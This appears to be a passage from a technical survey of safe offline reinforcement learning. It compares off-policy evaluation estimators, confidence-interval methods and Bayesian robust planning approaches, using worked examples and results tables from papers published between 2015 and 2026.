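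Ordinary DQN's policies performed much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of them had the lowest possible performance. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average with every threshold of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% with thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted method stayed far below the baseline. These results suggest copying the baseline where data are thin is useful well beyond small grids, but the guarantee does not extend to neural networks or pseudo-counts.

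SPIBB copies the baseline's faults wherever the data are thin, so if a hospital's current rule sometimes gives a dangerous dose, SPIBB will keep giving it in those cases. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by using the records to calculate, for each action, a worst-case probability of ending in an unsafe state. It removes actions with too high a probability from both the baseline and the new policy, then runs SPIBB. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of policies with this shield did better than the average policy without it, at every dataset size.

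### SPIBB and importance sampling

Laroche and colleagues argue against importance sampling because its estimates have high variance and the number of trajectories it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. In SPIBB's bound, the allowance for error grows only in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ) if V_max stays the same. In that case, if the horizon doubles, the threshold must be four times as high to keep the allowance constant.

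The benchmark by Laroche and colleagues is weaker evidence because its version of high-confidence policy improvement differs from the 2015 algorithm. This version mixes a learned policy with the baseline in steps of 0.1, computes a lower bound for each mixture on the test data, and returns the mixture with the highest bound. That reintroduces the multiple comparisons that the 2015 algorithm avoids. Laroche and colleagues also set δ to 0.9, which gave the best compromise in their tests but means a confidence level of only 10%.

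Importance sampling still has the advantage, as they acknowledge, of needing no model of the environment, so its guarantees also hold when the number of states is infinite. In the advertising problem, where almost no state occurs twice, every state-action pair would fall below any reasonable count threshold, so SPIBB with exact counts would return the baseline unchanged. Importance sampling can also give informative bounds with the amount of data some users have, as Theorem 1 did on mountain car, where each run lasted only 20 decisions.

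## Narrower intervals for long tasks and small samples, 2016 to 2026

Importance sampling gave a useful bound on mountain car partly because the two policies were fairly similar. If they differ at every step, even 20 decisions can be too many. Suppose each decision is between two actions, the behavior policy picks either with probability one half, and the evaluation policy always picks the first. A recorded run matches the evaluation policy only if it takes the first action all 20 times, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. A matching run has an importance weight of 1,048,576, and every other run has a weight of zero.

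*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves a theorem using an example in which the only reward is 1, given for taking the first action at all L steps. The evaluation policy always does this, so its return is always 1. The importance-sampling estimate from n runs has variance (2ᴸ − 1)/n, so each extra step roughly doubles the data needed for the same accuracy.

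With 100,000 runs of 20 decisions, 91% of datasets contain no matching run and give an estimate of 0. Most of the others contain exactly one and give an estimate of 10.5. Truncating the weights does not help, because only the runs with the huge weight are informative. Theorem 1's 95% lower bound would typically need about 60 million runs to reach 0.5.

### Weighting each reward separately

If w_t is the product of the first t probability ratios in a run, the per-decision estimator is

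Σ γᵗ⁻¹ w_t r_t, averaged over the runs.

It needs the same information as ordinary importance sampling and has no advantage over it if the only reward comes at the end, as in the example.

The weighted version divides w_t by its average over all the recorded runs. This makes the estimate more stable but biased. The exact inequalities no longer apply, because they require an average of independent values and the weighted estimate isn't one. Guo and colleagues prove that the horizon problem remains. In their example, the weighted estimate is 0 until the first matching run appears and exactly 1 from then on. It takes about 3.1 million runs to have a 95% chance of at least one match.

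### Correcting a prediction

Doubly robust estimation starts from a prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. In the earlier hospital example, the new policy gives drug B to 80% of patients instead of 10%, so each recorded patient on B has a weight of 8. Suppose that separate records predict recovery rates of 0.5 on A and 0.7 on B, so the predicted recovery rate under the new policy is 0.66. Each patient contributes 0.66 plus the importance weight times the difference between the patient's actual outcome and the predicted recovery rate for the drug they received. A patient who recovers on B counts as 0.66 + 8 × (1 − 0.7) = 3.06, and one who does not counts as 0.66 + 8 × (0 − 0.7) = −4.94.

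If the predictions are right, the standard deviation per patient falls from 2.02 to 1.16, which has about the same effect as tripling the data. The remaining variation comes from chance in the recoveries.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to many decisions. Let V̂(s) be the predicted remaining return from state s under the evaluation policy, and Q̂(s,a) the prediction if the run first takes action a. The estimate for a run is D₁, which comes from working backward from D_{L+1} = 0:

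D_t = V̂(s_t) + [π_e(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t)] · [ r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ].

The average of D₁ over the runs is unbiased, however bad the predictions are, if the user knows the behavior policy's probabilities and makes the predictions from data other than these runs. If the user has to estimate the probabilities, the average is still approximately right when either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are accurate, which is why the method is called "doubly robust".

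In the 20-step example, perfect predictions make the estimate exactly 1 on every run. If the predicted return of the evaluation policy is instead 0.5 at every step, the one matching run in a million gives 524,288.5 and every other run gives 0.5. The estimator is unbiased, but in 91% of datasets with 100,000 runs it returns the wrong prediction, 0.5.

Jiang and Li also show that if every history leads to a different state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions. Even that variance contains the squared products of the ratios, so it can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

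The researchers tested the doubly robust estimator on mountain car with 100 decisions per run, a uniformly random behavior policy and 5,000 recorded runs. When the runs were suitably split between making predictions and correcting them, the estimator was more accurate than both kinds of importance sampling for all four evaluation policies. In a test of safe improvement, it led to much larger gains than importance sampling, which could not accept policies very different from the old one. When the researchers deliberately trained bad candidates, the doubly robust version was about as safe as importance sampling with 5,000 runs. However, the stated confidence does not apply to the chosen policy, because the procedure picked the highest of 40 approximate lower bounds, which reintroduces the risk of multiple comparisons.

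Exact bounds are also harder to apply to doubly robust estimates. Theorem 1 requires nonnegative values, but a doubly robust estimate can have a long lower tail, as the value of −4.94 suggests. Cutting off that tail would raise the mean.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that unbiasedness matters less in practice because exact bounds often need so much data that people use approximate ones instead. Their weighted doubly robust estimator divides the importance weights by their sum, as weighted importance sampling does. Their second estimator, MAGIC, combines the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one in the proportions that minimize the estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier estimators.

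### Weighting states instead of whole runs

Per-decision weighting leaves out the ratios that come after a reward, and many earlier ratios may also be unnecessary if the effects of early actions fade. Guo and colleagues describe a simulated taxi that must find a passenger at one of four random places. Its location just after the pickup follows the same distribution under both policies, so the ratios from before the pickup are irrelevant to later rewards. Dropping them reduced the mean squared error by about a factor of ten.

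The INCRIS algorithm automatically chooses how many of the most recent importance ratios to keep for each reward. It estimates the bias from dropping earlier ratios and the variance from keeping them, then picks the number with the smallest estimated error. In a test on a problem that resembles diabetes treatment, where one day affects the next only slightly, INCRIS had about a tenth of the error of the other importance-sampling estimators.

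Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, replace the whole product of past ratios with a single number for the current state. Let d_e(s) and d_b(s) be the discounted shares of time that the evaluation and behavior policies spend in state s, and let κ(s) = d_e(s)/d_b(s). The weight of a recorded decision is

m_t = γᵗ⁻¹ · κ(s_t) · π_e(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t),

and the performance estimate is

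(1/(1 − γ)) · Σ m_t r_t / Σ m_t,

where the sums run over all decisions in all runs. There is only one action ratio in each weight, however long the run.

In their example, the states form a circle, and the two actions move one step clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 90% of the time and the new one 10%. Over 20 steps, the importance weight of a run can reach 9²⁰, about 10¹⁹. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so κ(s) = 1 everywhere and no weight exceeds 9, apart from any discounting.

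κ is usually unknown, and the data contain no runs of the new policy to compare with, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. Without discounting, the weight of a state must equal the average, over recorded arrivals there, of the previous state's weight times the action ratio. For example, if every arrival comes from a state with weight 1 by an action the new policy takes twice as often, the state's weight must be 2. When states are continuous, the data seldom contain two arrivals at the same state, so the algorithm checks the condition on average, using many test functions of the state, and picks the κ whose largest violation is smallest. With unlimited data, the error in the estimated reward per step is no larger than that violation if the test functions include the new policy's true value function.

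The method also needs the old policy to visit every relevant state. Liu and colleagues tested it on a taxi problem with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. On the taxi problem, it was almost as accurate as averaging the returns from runs of the new policy. Longer runs on that problem made it more accurate but made importance sampling less accurate. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with predicted values, so the estimate is accurate if either the weights or the predicted values are accurate.

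State weights do not help in the 20-step example of Guo and colleagues. The random policy reaches the last rewarding state once in 2¹⁹ runs on average, so κ for that state is 524,288. A dataset of 100,000 runs probably contains no visits to it, and without one, no estimator has any data on what happens there. These remedies remove the exponential dependence on the horizon only where different histories lead to the same states often enough.

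### Working backward from the last step

Fitted Q-evaluation uses no importance weights. It starts at the last decision and estimates the value of each action there from the recorded rewards. It then moves back one step at a time. For each state and action at step t, the estimate is

Q̂_t(s,a) = average of [ r_t + V̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) ] over recorded visits,

with V̂_t(s) = Σ π_e(a|s) Q̂_t(s,a). The performance estimate is the average of V̂₁ over starting states. With many or continuous states, a regression replaces the average. The method does not need to know the behavior policy, but the regression must be able to represent the values that arise at every step, or its errors can build up on the way back.

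With a finite number of states and simple averages, the result is the same as the evaluation policy's performance in the estimated model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give its variance for large n as σ²/n, where

σ² = Σ_t E_b[ ( d_{e,t}(s,a)/d_{b,t}(s,a) )² · Var( r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s,a ) ].

Here d_{e,t} and d_{b,t} are the probabilities that the evaluation and behavior policies, respectively, reach state s and take action a at step t, and E_b averages over the behavior policy. The formula adds terms across steps instead of multiplying them. If the ratio d_{e,t}/d_{b,t} never exceeds C, σ² is at most C times the variance of the evaluation policy's return. With enough data, fitted Q-evaluation therefore needs at most about C times as many runs as testing the evaluation policy directly. In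 the 20-step example, C is over a million.

### Building intervals by resampling

Hanna, Stone and Niekum combined the bootstrap with model-based estimates in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016). They resample whole runs, fit a model to each new dataset and estimate the evaluation policy's performance under each model. The spread of these estimates gives the lower bound. A second version uses the weighted doubly robust estimator instead of the model alone. The model-based version gives narrow intervals, but if the model has the wrong form, every fitted model has much the same error, and more data narrows the interval around a wrong value.

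Hao and colleagues (2021) applied the bootstrap to fitted Q-evaluation and proved that the intervals' coverage approaches the intended level as the number of runs grows. They also showed that the procedure should resample whole runs, because resampling single transitions ignores the dependence between transitions in the same run.

Wang and colleagues generate new runs instead of resampling old ones. They estimate the transition probabilities, simulate the behavior policy in the estimated model to produce n new runs, and apply fitted Q-evaluation to them. They repeat this and compare each estimate with the evaluation policy's actual performance in the estimated model, which shows how large the error tends to be. The method can also use fragments of runs. Its guarantee is asymptotic and assumes a finite number of states and a behavior policy that reaches everything the evaluation policy does.

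They compared three bootstrap methods on two problems. The first has two states and ten decisions. In the second, a walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −50 for falling and −1 for any other move. They repeated each setting 100 times. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true performance, followed by their average width.

| Problem | Recorded runs | Resampled runs | Resampled transitions | Simulated runs |
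| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two states | 50 | 91%, 2.98 | 93%, 3.29 | 89%, 2.13 |
| Two states | 100 | 92%, 1.53 | 93%, 1.77 | 93%, 1.36 |
| Two states | 1,000 | 95%, 0.39 | 94%, 0.39 | 95%, 0.39 |
| Cliff | 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| Cliff | 100 | 99%, 66.5 | 100%, 263.9 | 86%, 95.9 |
| Cliff | 200 | 94%, 5.56 | 90%, 5.54 | 88%, 5.57 |
| Cliff | 1,000 | 94%, 2.47 | 95%, 2.52 | 94%, 2.50 |

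On the two-state problem with 50 runs, the new method's intervals were 28% narrower than those from resampled runs, with similar coverage. On the cliff problem with 50 runs, the new method's intervals missed the true performance 28% of the time instead of 5%, although they were hundreds of points wide. Coverage was still low with 200 runs, and the new method had no advantage in width. One likely reason for the low coverage is that an estimated model assigns zero probability to outcomes missing from the records, so they never appear in the simulated datasets. With 500 or more runs, the three methods were nearly equal.

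### Building intervals from the Bellman equation

Another approach works out which value functions the data can rule out. For the true value function Q of the evaluation policy, the quantity

r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

averages zero over the possible outcomes of any state and action. Feng and colleagues (2020) measure how far each candidate function departs from this in the data. They keep every candidate whose departure could be due to chance, and the interval runs from the lowest to the highest performance among the functions they keep. A kernel, which measures the similarity between states and actions, lets them pool neighboring data. The proof is the containment argument from robust planning: if the set includes the true function, the interval includes the true performance. In 2021, Feng and colleagues extended the method to dependent data from a mixture of unknown behavior policies.

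CoinDICE, by Dai and colleagues (2020), varies the weights on the recorded transitions instead. It calculates the evaluation policy's performance under every set of weights close enough to equal and reports the lowest and highest values. It also works when the behavior policy is unknown.

These intervals differ in what their guarantees require:

| Interval | Sample sizes the guarantee covers | Main assumption |
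| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem 1, on importance-weighted returns | Any | Known action probabilities |
| Kernel Bellman bounds | Any | The function class contains the true value function |
| CoinDICE | Any, with a suitably wide set of weights; large samples otherwise | The function classes contain the true value function and state weights |
| Bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation | Large | Good coverage and a correct function class |
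| Bootstrap with simulated runs | Large | Good coverage and finitely many states |
| *Bootstrapping with Models* | No consistency proof | A model of the right form |

Methods that avoid multiplying importance weights rely on an assumption about value functions or models instead of knowledge of the behavior policy. If the chosen function class is too simple, even an interval with a finite-sample proof can miss the true performance with probability far above δ.

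### Tighter bounds from few runs

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives a bound on the mean that is valid at every sample size and at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. Anderson's inequality uses a band that must contain the whole distribution. The new bound is instead a quantile of worst-case means, each calculated from simulated positions of the sample within the distribution.

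Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive bounds from betting in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the true mean could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1. After each run with value X, the capital changes by the factor

1 + λ(X − m),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing X. If the true mean is m or less, these bets are not favorable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the analyst rejects m. The 95% lower bound is the lowest value that the data do not reject.

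Suppose half of 50 returns are 0.5 and half are 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.6. Betting with a fixed stake of 1.5 gives a lower bound of 0.55, compared with 0.47 from Anderson's inequality, 0.43 from Hoeffding's and 0.39 from the empirical Bernstein inequality. Student's t gives 0.58, but without an exact guarantee. A stake of 1 would give 0.53, so practical versions of betting adjust the stake using earlier runs.

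For a lower bound, X can be arbitrarily large as long as it is never negative and λ is at most 1/m, so the method suits importance-weighted returns. The guarantee also covers all sample sizes at once, so a company could check the bound after every run without raising the 5% risk. In the 20-step example, a well-chosen stake would reduce the data typically needed for a lower bound of 0.5 from about 60 million runs to about 16 million, but each extra decision still doubles the number of runs needed.

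### Intervals for one future return

Conformal prediction instead gives an interval for the return of the next run. It fits a predictor on one part of the data and measures the predictor's errors on another. A quantile of those errors sets the width of the interval around a new prediction. If the old and new runs come from the same distribution, the interval has the stated coverage at any sample size, even if the predictions are poor. A new policy changes that distribution, so the quantile has to be corrected with importance weights.

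More data narrows the confidence interval for a policy's mean return toward a single value, but it cannot do this for the return of the next run, because individual runs still vary by chance.

The usual conformal guarantee also averages over datasets, so coverage may be much lower for some datasets than for others. For problems with one decision, *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) gives an interval that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded data, contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of future rewards.

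Their method keeps each record with a probability proportional to its importance weight, so the kept rewards are a sample from the new policy's reward distribution. In the hospital example, it would keep all the patients who received B and about 3% of those who received A, an average of 12.5 of every 100 patients. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a finite interval needs at least 29 kept records for calibration. If the analyst uses half the kept records for calibration, the hospital needs about 460 patients. In the 20-step example, applying the same step to whole runs would keep about one run in a million.

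Such an interval can also bound the mean, though loosely. If returns are never negative and at least 90% of them exceed y, the mean is at least 0.9y.

### Adding synthetic runs

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to add synthetic runs to scarce real ones. Simply mixing the two can produce a misleading interval. In an inventory problem, importance sampling on the mixed data gave a 95% interval only about 55 wide, which missed the true performance of −428.5.

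Their estimator DR-PPI corrects the model with real runs:

average synthetic return + average of [ w(τ)G(τ) − average synthetic return from the same starting state ].

The second average is over real runs held out from the model's training. This correction removes the model's error on average, and the coverage of an interval based on the normal distribution approaches the intended level as the number of runs grows. But the correction still contains the full importance weight w(τ), so it brings back the variance of importance sampling. Mandyam and colleagues sometimes limit the largest weights, which introduces a bias that their proof does not include.

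They tested the method on the inventory problem, simulated sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, and records of potassium treatment from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. The table compares the widths of the 95% intervals. The last column gives the coverage of DR-PPI over 50 repetitions, or 25 for the robot.

| Problem | True performance | Importance sampling, normal interval | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI | DR-PPI coverage |
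| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | −428.5 | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 96% |
| Half Cheetah | 1,976 | 282 | 272 | 282 | 96% |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 98% |

Compared with bootstrapped importance sampling, DR-PPI gave an interval a fifth narrower on the sepsis problem and nearly the same width on the inventory problem. On the other two problems, bootstrapped importance sampling gave slightly narrower intervals. The inventory interval's width is more than four times the magnitude of the true performance, so it would seldom justify a change of policy. For the hospital records, the reference value comes from patients who received higher doses, and they may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

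A second method, CP-Gen, estimates performance from one starting state. It pairs real and synthetic runs with the same start, uses weighted conformal prediction to find a band for the difference in their returns, and adds this band to the average synthetic return. Since exact matches are rare in continuous problems, it pools runs with similar starting states and return differences. The proof allows for some loss of coverage from this pooling. The 95% intervals covered the true value 98% of the time on inventory, 94% on MIMIC-IV, and 92% on both sepsis and Half Cheetah. On Half Cheetah, the interval was 40 wide, compared with 190 for an earlier conformal method by Foffano and colleagues (2023).

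Mandyam and colleagues present these as confidence intervals for expected return, but their theorem guarantees only that the band contains the return difference for a new pair of runs, not the average difference. Suppose real and synthetic returns agree in 98% of pairs, but in the other 2% the real run ends in an accident that lowers the return by 100. The band between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles contains only zero, while the average difference is −2. The interval would then overstate the policy's performance because the model does not reproduce these rare accidents.

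Both methods also depend on the behavior policy's action probabilities. In the inventory problem, the behavior policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When the researchers shifted ten of these probabilities by 0.01, the coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 90% for DR-PPI and 84% for CP-Gen.

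## Smaller sets of plausible models, 2019 to 2026

Each interval in the previous section applies to one policy, so an analyst who searches through many policies must correct for the search or use fresh test data. Robust planning, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return over an ambiguity set of plausible models, needs neither because its bound holds for every policy at once. But it is too cautious, largely because the usual sets also allow for model errors that barely affect the return.

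### Width along the value function

Behzadian and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2019, found that a set's volume matters less than its width in one direction. Let z(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γv̂(s′) be the value of moving to state s′, where v̂ is the robust planner's value function. The span of the set 𝒫(s,a) is the largest difference in expected value between two of its members:

β(s,a) = max over p and q in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ (p(s′) − q(s′)) z(s′).

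If two next states have the same value, shifting probability from one to the other leaves the expected value unchanged. A set of plausible models can therefore be very wide in that direction without lowering the guaranteed return.

Let y* be the highest return that any policy can guarantee under the percentile criterion, which requires a policy to reach the stated level in a share 1 − δ of the plausible models. Let ρ̂ be the robust planner's guarantee. If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ is below one half, then

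0 ≤ y* − ρ̂ ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · max β(s,a),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. The left side holds because ρ̂ is itself a valid guarantee. For the right side, suppose the true model is in the set. Worst-case planning then underestimates an action's value by at most the span at each step, and over a discounted run these errors add up to at most the span divided by 1 − γ. No policy's true return can exceed ρ̂ by more than that, except with probability δ. If y* were higher still, some policy would exceed that limit with probability at least 1 − δ, which is impossible when δ is below one half.

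### How the algorithm reshapes a set

Behzadian and colleagues use weighted balls around the posterior mean p̄, such as all distributions p with

Σ w(s′) |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ.

A large weight on a state leaves little room for error in that state's probability. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find the best policy for the average model and use its value function to calculate z for every state and action.
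2. Draw models from the posterior. For each state-action pair, find the smallest equally weighted ball that contains a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws.
3. Replace the equal weights with weights proportional to |z(s′) − λ|, where λ is a reference value near the middle of the z values.
4. Recompute the size ψ so that the reshaped ball again contains a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws.
5. Run ordinary robust planning with the new sets.

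The weights in step 3 minimize an upper bound on the span and take linear time to compute. Step 4 is needed because new weights change how much of the posterior a ball contains. With this step, poor weights lower the guaranteed return but do not invalidate the guarantee.

The Bayesian version treats the records as fixed and only the model as random, so the analyst can use the same records to choose the weights and the size of the set. The frequentist version requires separate data for the weights, and Behzadian and colleagues prove concentration inequalities for weighted balls in that version.

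### The three-outcome example in full

In the earlier example of excess caution, one uncertain transition leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The example uses δ = 0.2 and a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, which results from a uniform prior after nine observed transitions to each of the first two states and none to the third.

The expected return is 0.25 − 1.25x, where x is the probability of the third state. Under the posterior, x has a Beta(1, 20) distribution, so Pr(x > t) = (1 − t)²⁰, which equals 0.2 when t = 0.0773. The exact 80% guarantee is therefore 0.153, given earlier as about 0.15. The mean of x is 1/21, so the posterior mean return is 0.19, and an 80% guarantee needs to be only about 0.04 lower than that.

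| Method | Source | Published 80% guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard set | Behzadian and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Standard set | Lobo and colleagues | 0.025 |
| Reshaped set | Behzadian and colleagues | 0.16 |
| Direct calculation | Lobo and colleagues | 0.17 |

The last two figures are slightly above 0.153, the upper limit for a valid 80% guarantee here, presumably because both groups worked from random draws. The 0.16 figure also does not match the weights and size printed with it, which imply about 0.08.

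By exact calculation, an equally weighted ball needs an L1 radius of about 0.31 to hold 80% of the posterior, and it guarantees a return of roughly zero. The printed weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, which corresponds to λ = 0, and they guarantee about 0.08. Setting λ to the median value, 0.25, puts all the weight on the third state and guarantees 0.13. If λ is instead halfway between the highest and lowest values, at −0.375, all three states are equally far from it, so the weights are equal and reshaping does not improve the guarantee.

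Even the best ball stays below 0.153 because a ball is symmetric around the mean. It excludes models in which the bad outcome is unusually unlikely, although these could not hurt the user. Excluding them uses up about 6 of the 20 percentage points of permitted failure.

### Guarantees on five test problems

Behzadian and colleagues compared guarantees on five simulated problems, with 20 recorded transitions for each state and action. Two of the problems are RiverSwim, in which an agent swims against a current, and machine replacement, a version of Delage and Mannor's factory problem. The other three are controlling a pest population, ordering stock for an inventory, and balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the guaranteed returns for L1 balls with δ = 0.05.

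| Problem | Best return in average model | Bayesian, standard | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, standard | Frequentist, reshaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiverSwim | 63,080 | 25,252 | 47,284 | 12,555 | 29,472 |
| Machine replacement | −16.8 | −42.0 | −23.7 | −115.0 | −34.5 |
| Pest population | −4,127 | −25,741 | −12,200 | −27,501 | −27,047 |
| Inventory | 163.1 | 3.6 | 15.0 | −8.9 | 0.9 |
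| Cart-pole | 11.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Across the five problems, reshaping reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return in the average model by a factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. On RiverSwim, it closed more than half of the gap. On the inventory problem, even the reshaped Bayesian set guaranteed less than a tenth of the best return. A more elaborate optimization of the weights took longer and gave a lower guarantee than the simple formula on every problem.

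The confidence level in these tests is less certain than the table suggests. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so with δ = 0.05 each set must contain 99.6% of the posterior. Behzadian and colleagues drew only 20 models from the posterior, far too few to estimate that percentile. A ball that just reaches the farthest of 20 draws contains about 95% of the posterior on average, and with 12 such balls the chance that at least one excludes the true model could exceed one half.

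### A quantile instead of a set

A bound can be valid even if the set contains the true model with probability below 1 − δ. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) uses this fact in a method called RSVF, which chooses the location and shape of each set based on the value function. In *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), Petrik and Russel report that RSVF gives much tighter guarantees, but they still consider it too conservative because its guarantee never failed in their experiments.

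Lobo and colleagues (2023) avoid constructing a set at all. Their update is

v(s) ← max over a of VaR_α[ Σ p(s′) (r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)) ],

where VaR_α, the value at risk, is the α-quantile of the quantity in brackets over the posterior. The algorithm draws many models from the posterior. For each state and action, it calculates the one-step value under every drawn model and takes the α-quantile of the results. It keeps the action with the highest quantile and repeats the sweep until the values settle. The sweeps converge at least as fast as the robust update's guaranteed rate.

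In the three-outcome example, this calculation gives the exact guarantee of 0.153 with many draws. It would also correct the mistake in the earlier hand-worked update, where the robust planner chose an action with a 95% guarantee of 5.2 over one with a guarantee of 5.4.

With high probability, the final values v̂ are lower bounds on the true values of π̂, the policy that the algorithm returns. In any one state, the true one-step value of π̂'s action, calculated with v̂ for the next states, is below its α-quantile with probability at most α. If α = δ/S, the union bound over the S states implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the one-step value is at or above its α-quantile in every state. Applying the true Bellman update for π̂ to v̂ then lowers no value. Further updates cannot lower the values either, and they converge to the true value of π̂, so v̂ is a lower bound in every state.

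This argument divides δ only by the number of states, S, because π̂ takes one action in each state. It relies on the Bayesian reading, in which the data, and therefore π̂, are fixed. Behzadian and colleagues build sets that cover every action, so they divide δ by SA. The difference is modest in an example with 50 states, five actions, δ = 0.05 and normally distributed uncertainty, where the quantile is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean with α = δ/S and 3.5 with α = δ/(SA).

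Avoiding a credible region, which is a set that holds a stated share of the posterior, matters more. Lobo and colleagues show that the value-at-risk update is equivalent to robust planning with a set that depends on the value function and excludes only models with a one-step value below the quantile. For comparison, they derive the smallest set that would give the same quantiles for all value functions when data are plentiful. In at least one direction, any credible region extends farther than this set by a factor of at least

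√(χ²_{S−1,1−α}) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α),

where the numerator contains a chi-squared quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom and the denominator is a normal quantile. For α = 0.05, the factor is 1.9 with five states and 5.0 with 50.

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this by proving that a worst-case policy provides the least conservative lower confidence bound at a given significance level. But in that theorem, the failure probability falls exponentially as data accumulate. As α approaches zero, the factor above approaches 1, so the disadvantage of a full confidence region disappears, but the disadvantage remains for a user who keeps δ at 0.05.

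The value-at-risk update still treats each state separately, so in the earlier example of a run through ten uncertain states, its guarantee is as low as a rectangular set's and far below what the percentile criterion allows. Lobo and colleagues call this neglect of correlations between states the method's main limitation. The method also needs many draws when α is small. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, so on average only one in a thousand draws falls below the quantile.

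### How the resulting policies perform

Lobo and colleagues evaluated policies on models drawn from the posterior but not used for planning. They measured the return that each policy reaches in all but the worst 5% of these models, regardless of the level its planner guaranteed. One comparison method, a soft-robust planner, maximizes average return over the plausible models.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population, small | Pest population |
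| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value at risk | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Value at risk, normal approximation | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Standard Bayesian L1 set | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Reshaped Bayesian L1 set | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Standard frequentist set | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The two population problems differ in the number of posterior draws. Value at risk did clearly better than both Bayesian sets on these problems, but on RiverSwim the differences among the three were within the margin of error. So on a problem like RiverSwim, a better set may raise the return a planner can guarantee while hardly changing the return its policy achieves. Reshaping also barely improved policies based on frequentist sets, even though it had raised the guaranteed returns in Behzadian and colleagues'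 tests.

Soft-robust planning did slightly better than value at risk on the inventory problem. With δ = 0.3, it also did better on RiverSwim and the larger population problem, probably because a user who accepts more risk gives up less by planning for the average. However, soft-robust planning provides no probabilistic guarantee.

### What the prior contributes

All the Bayesian guarantees depend on the prior, and with few records the effect can be large. Suppose again that an analyst has 18 records, nine for each of the good outcomes and none for the bad one. The 80% guarantee is then:

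| Starting point | Guaranteed return |
| --- | --- |
| Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) prior | 0.20 |
| Uniform prior, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 0.15 |
| Uniform prior plus one imagined bad outcome | 0.08 |
| No prior, frequentist bound on the bad outcome | 0.14 |

The first two priors are both common choices for an analyst who claims to know little, yet their figures differ by 0.04, which is as much as requiring 80% confidence lowers the figure under the uniform prior. More records would shrink this difference, but with many states, some actions will always have few records, and their guarantees will depend mostly on the prior.

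A prior can also assign zero probability to some transitions. Behzadian and colleagues allow this and use it for RiverSwim, where the prior covers only the states that the swimmer can reach. This makes the sets of plausible models much smaller. But if a transition is ruled out by mistake, no amount of data can correct the error, because its probability stays at zero. A hierarchical prior can share information among states assumed to be similar. If they are similar, it can give usable estimates even with far fewer records than states.

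Lobo and colleagues drew the test models in their experiments from the same posterior as the planning models. An error in the prior would affect both equally, so the experiments cannot reveal it.

### Planning for the average plausible model

Recent work on posterior sampling goes further than soft-robust planning and treats caution itself as the problem. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages returns over the posterior instead of taking a low quantile. It bounds how far the best policy's average return over the posterior can fall below its true return. The bound is

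(2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(C·E),

where R is the largest reward, E is the average squared model error on the recorded states and actions, and C measures how well the records cover what the best policy does. It also constructs a problem with two plausible models in which the worst-case policy falls short of the best one.

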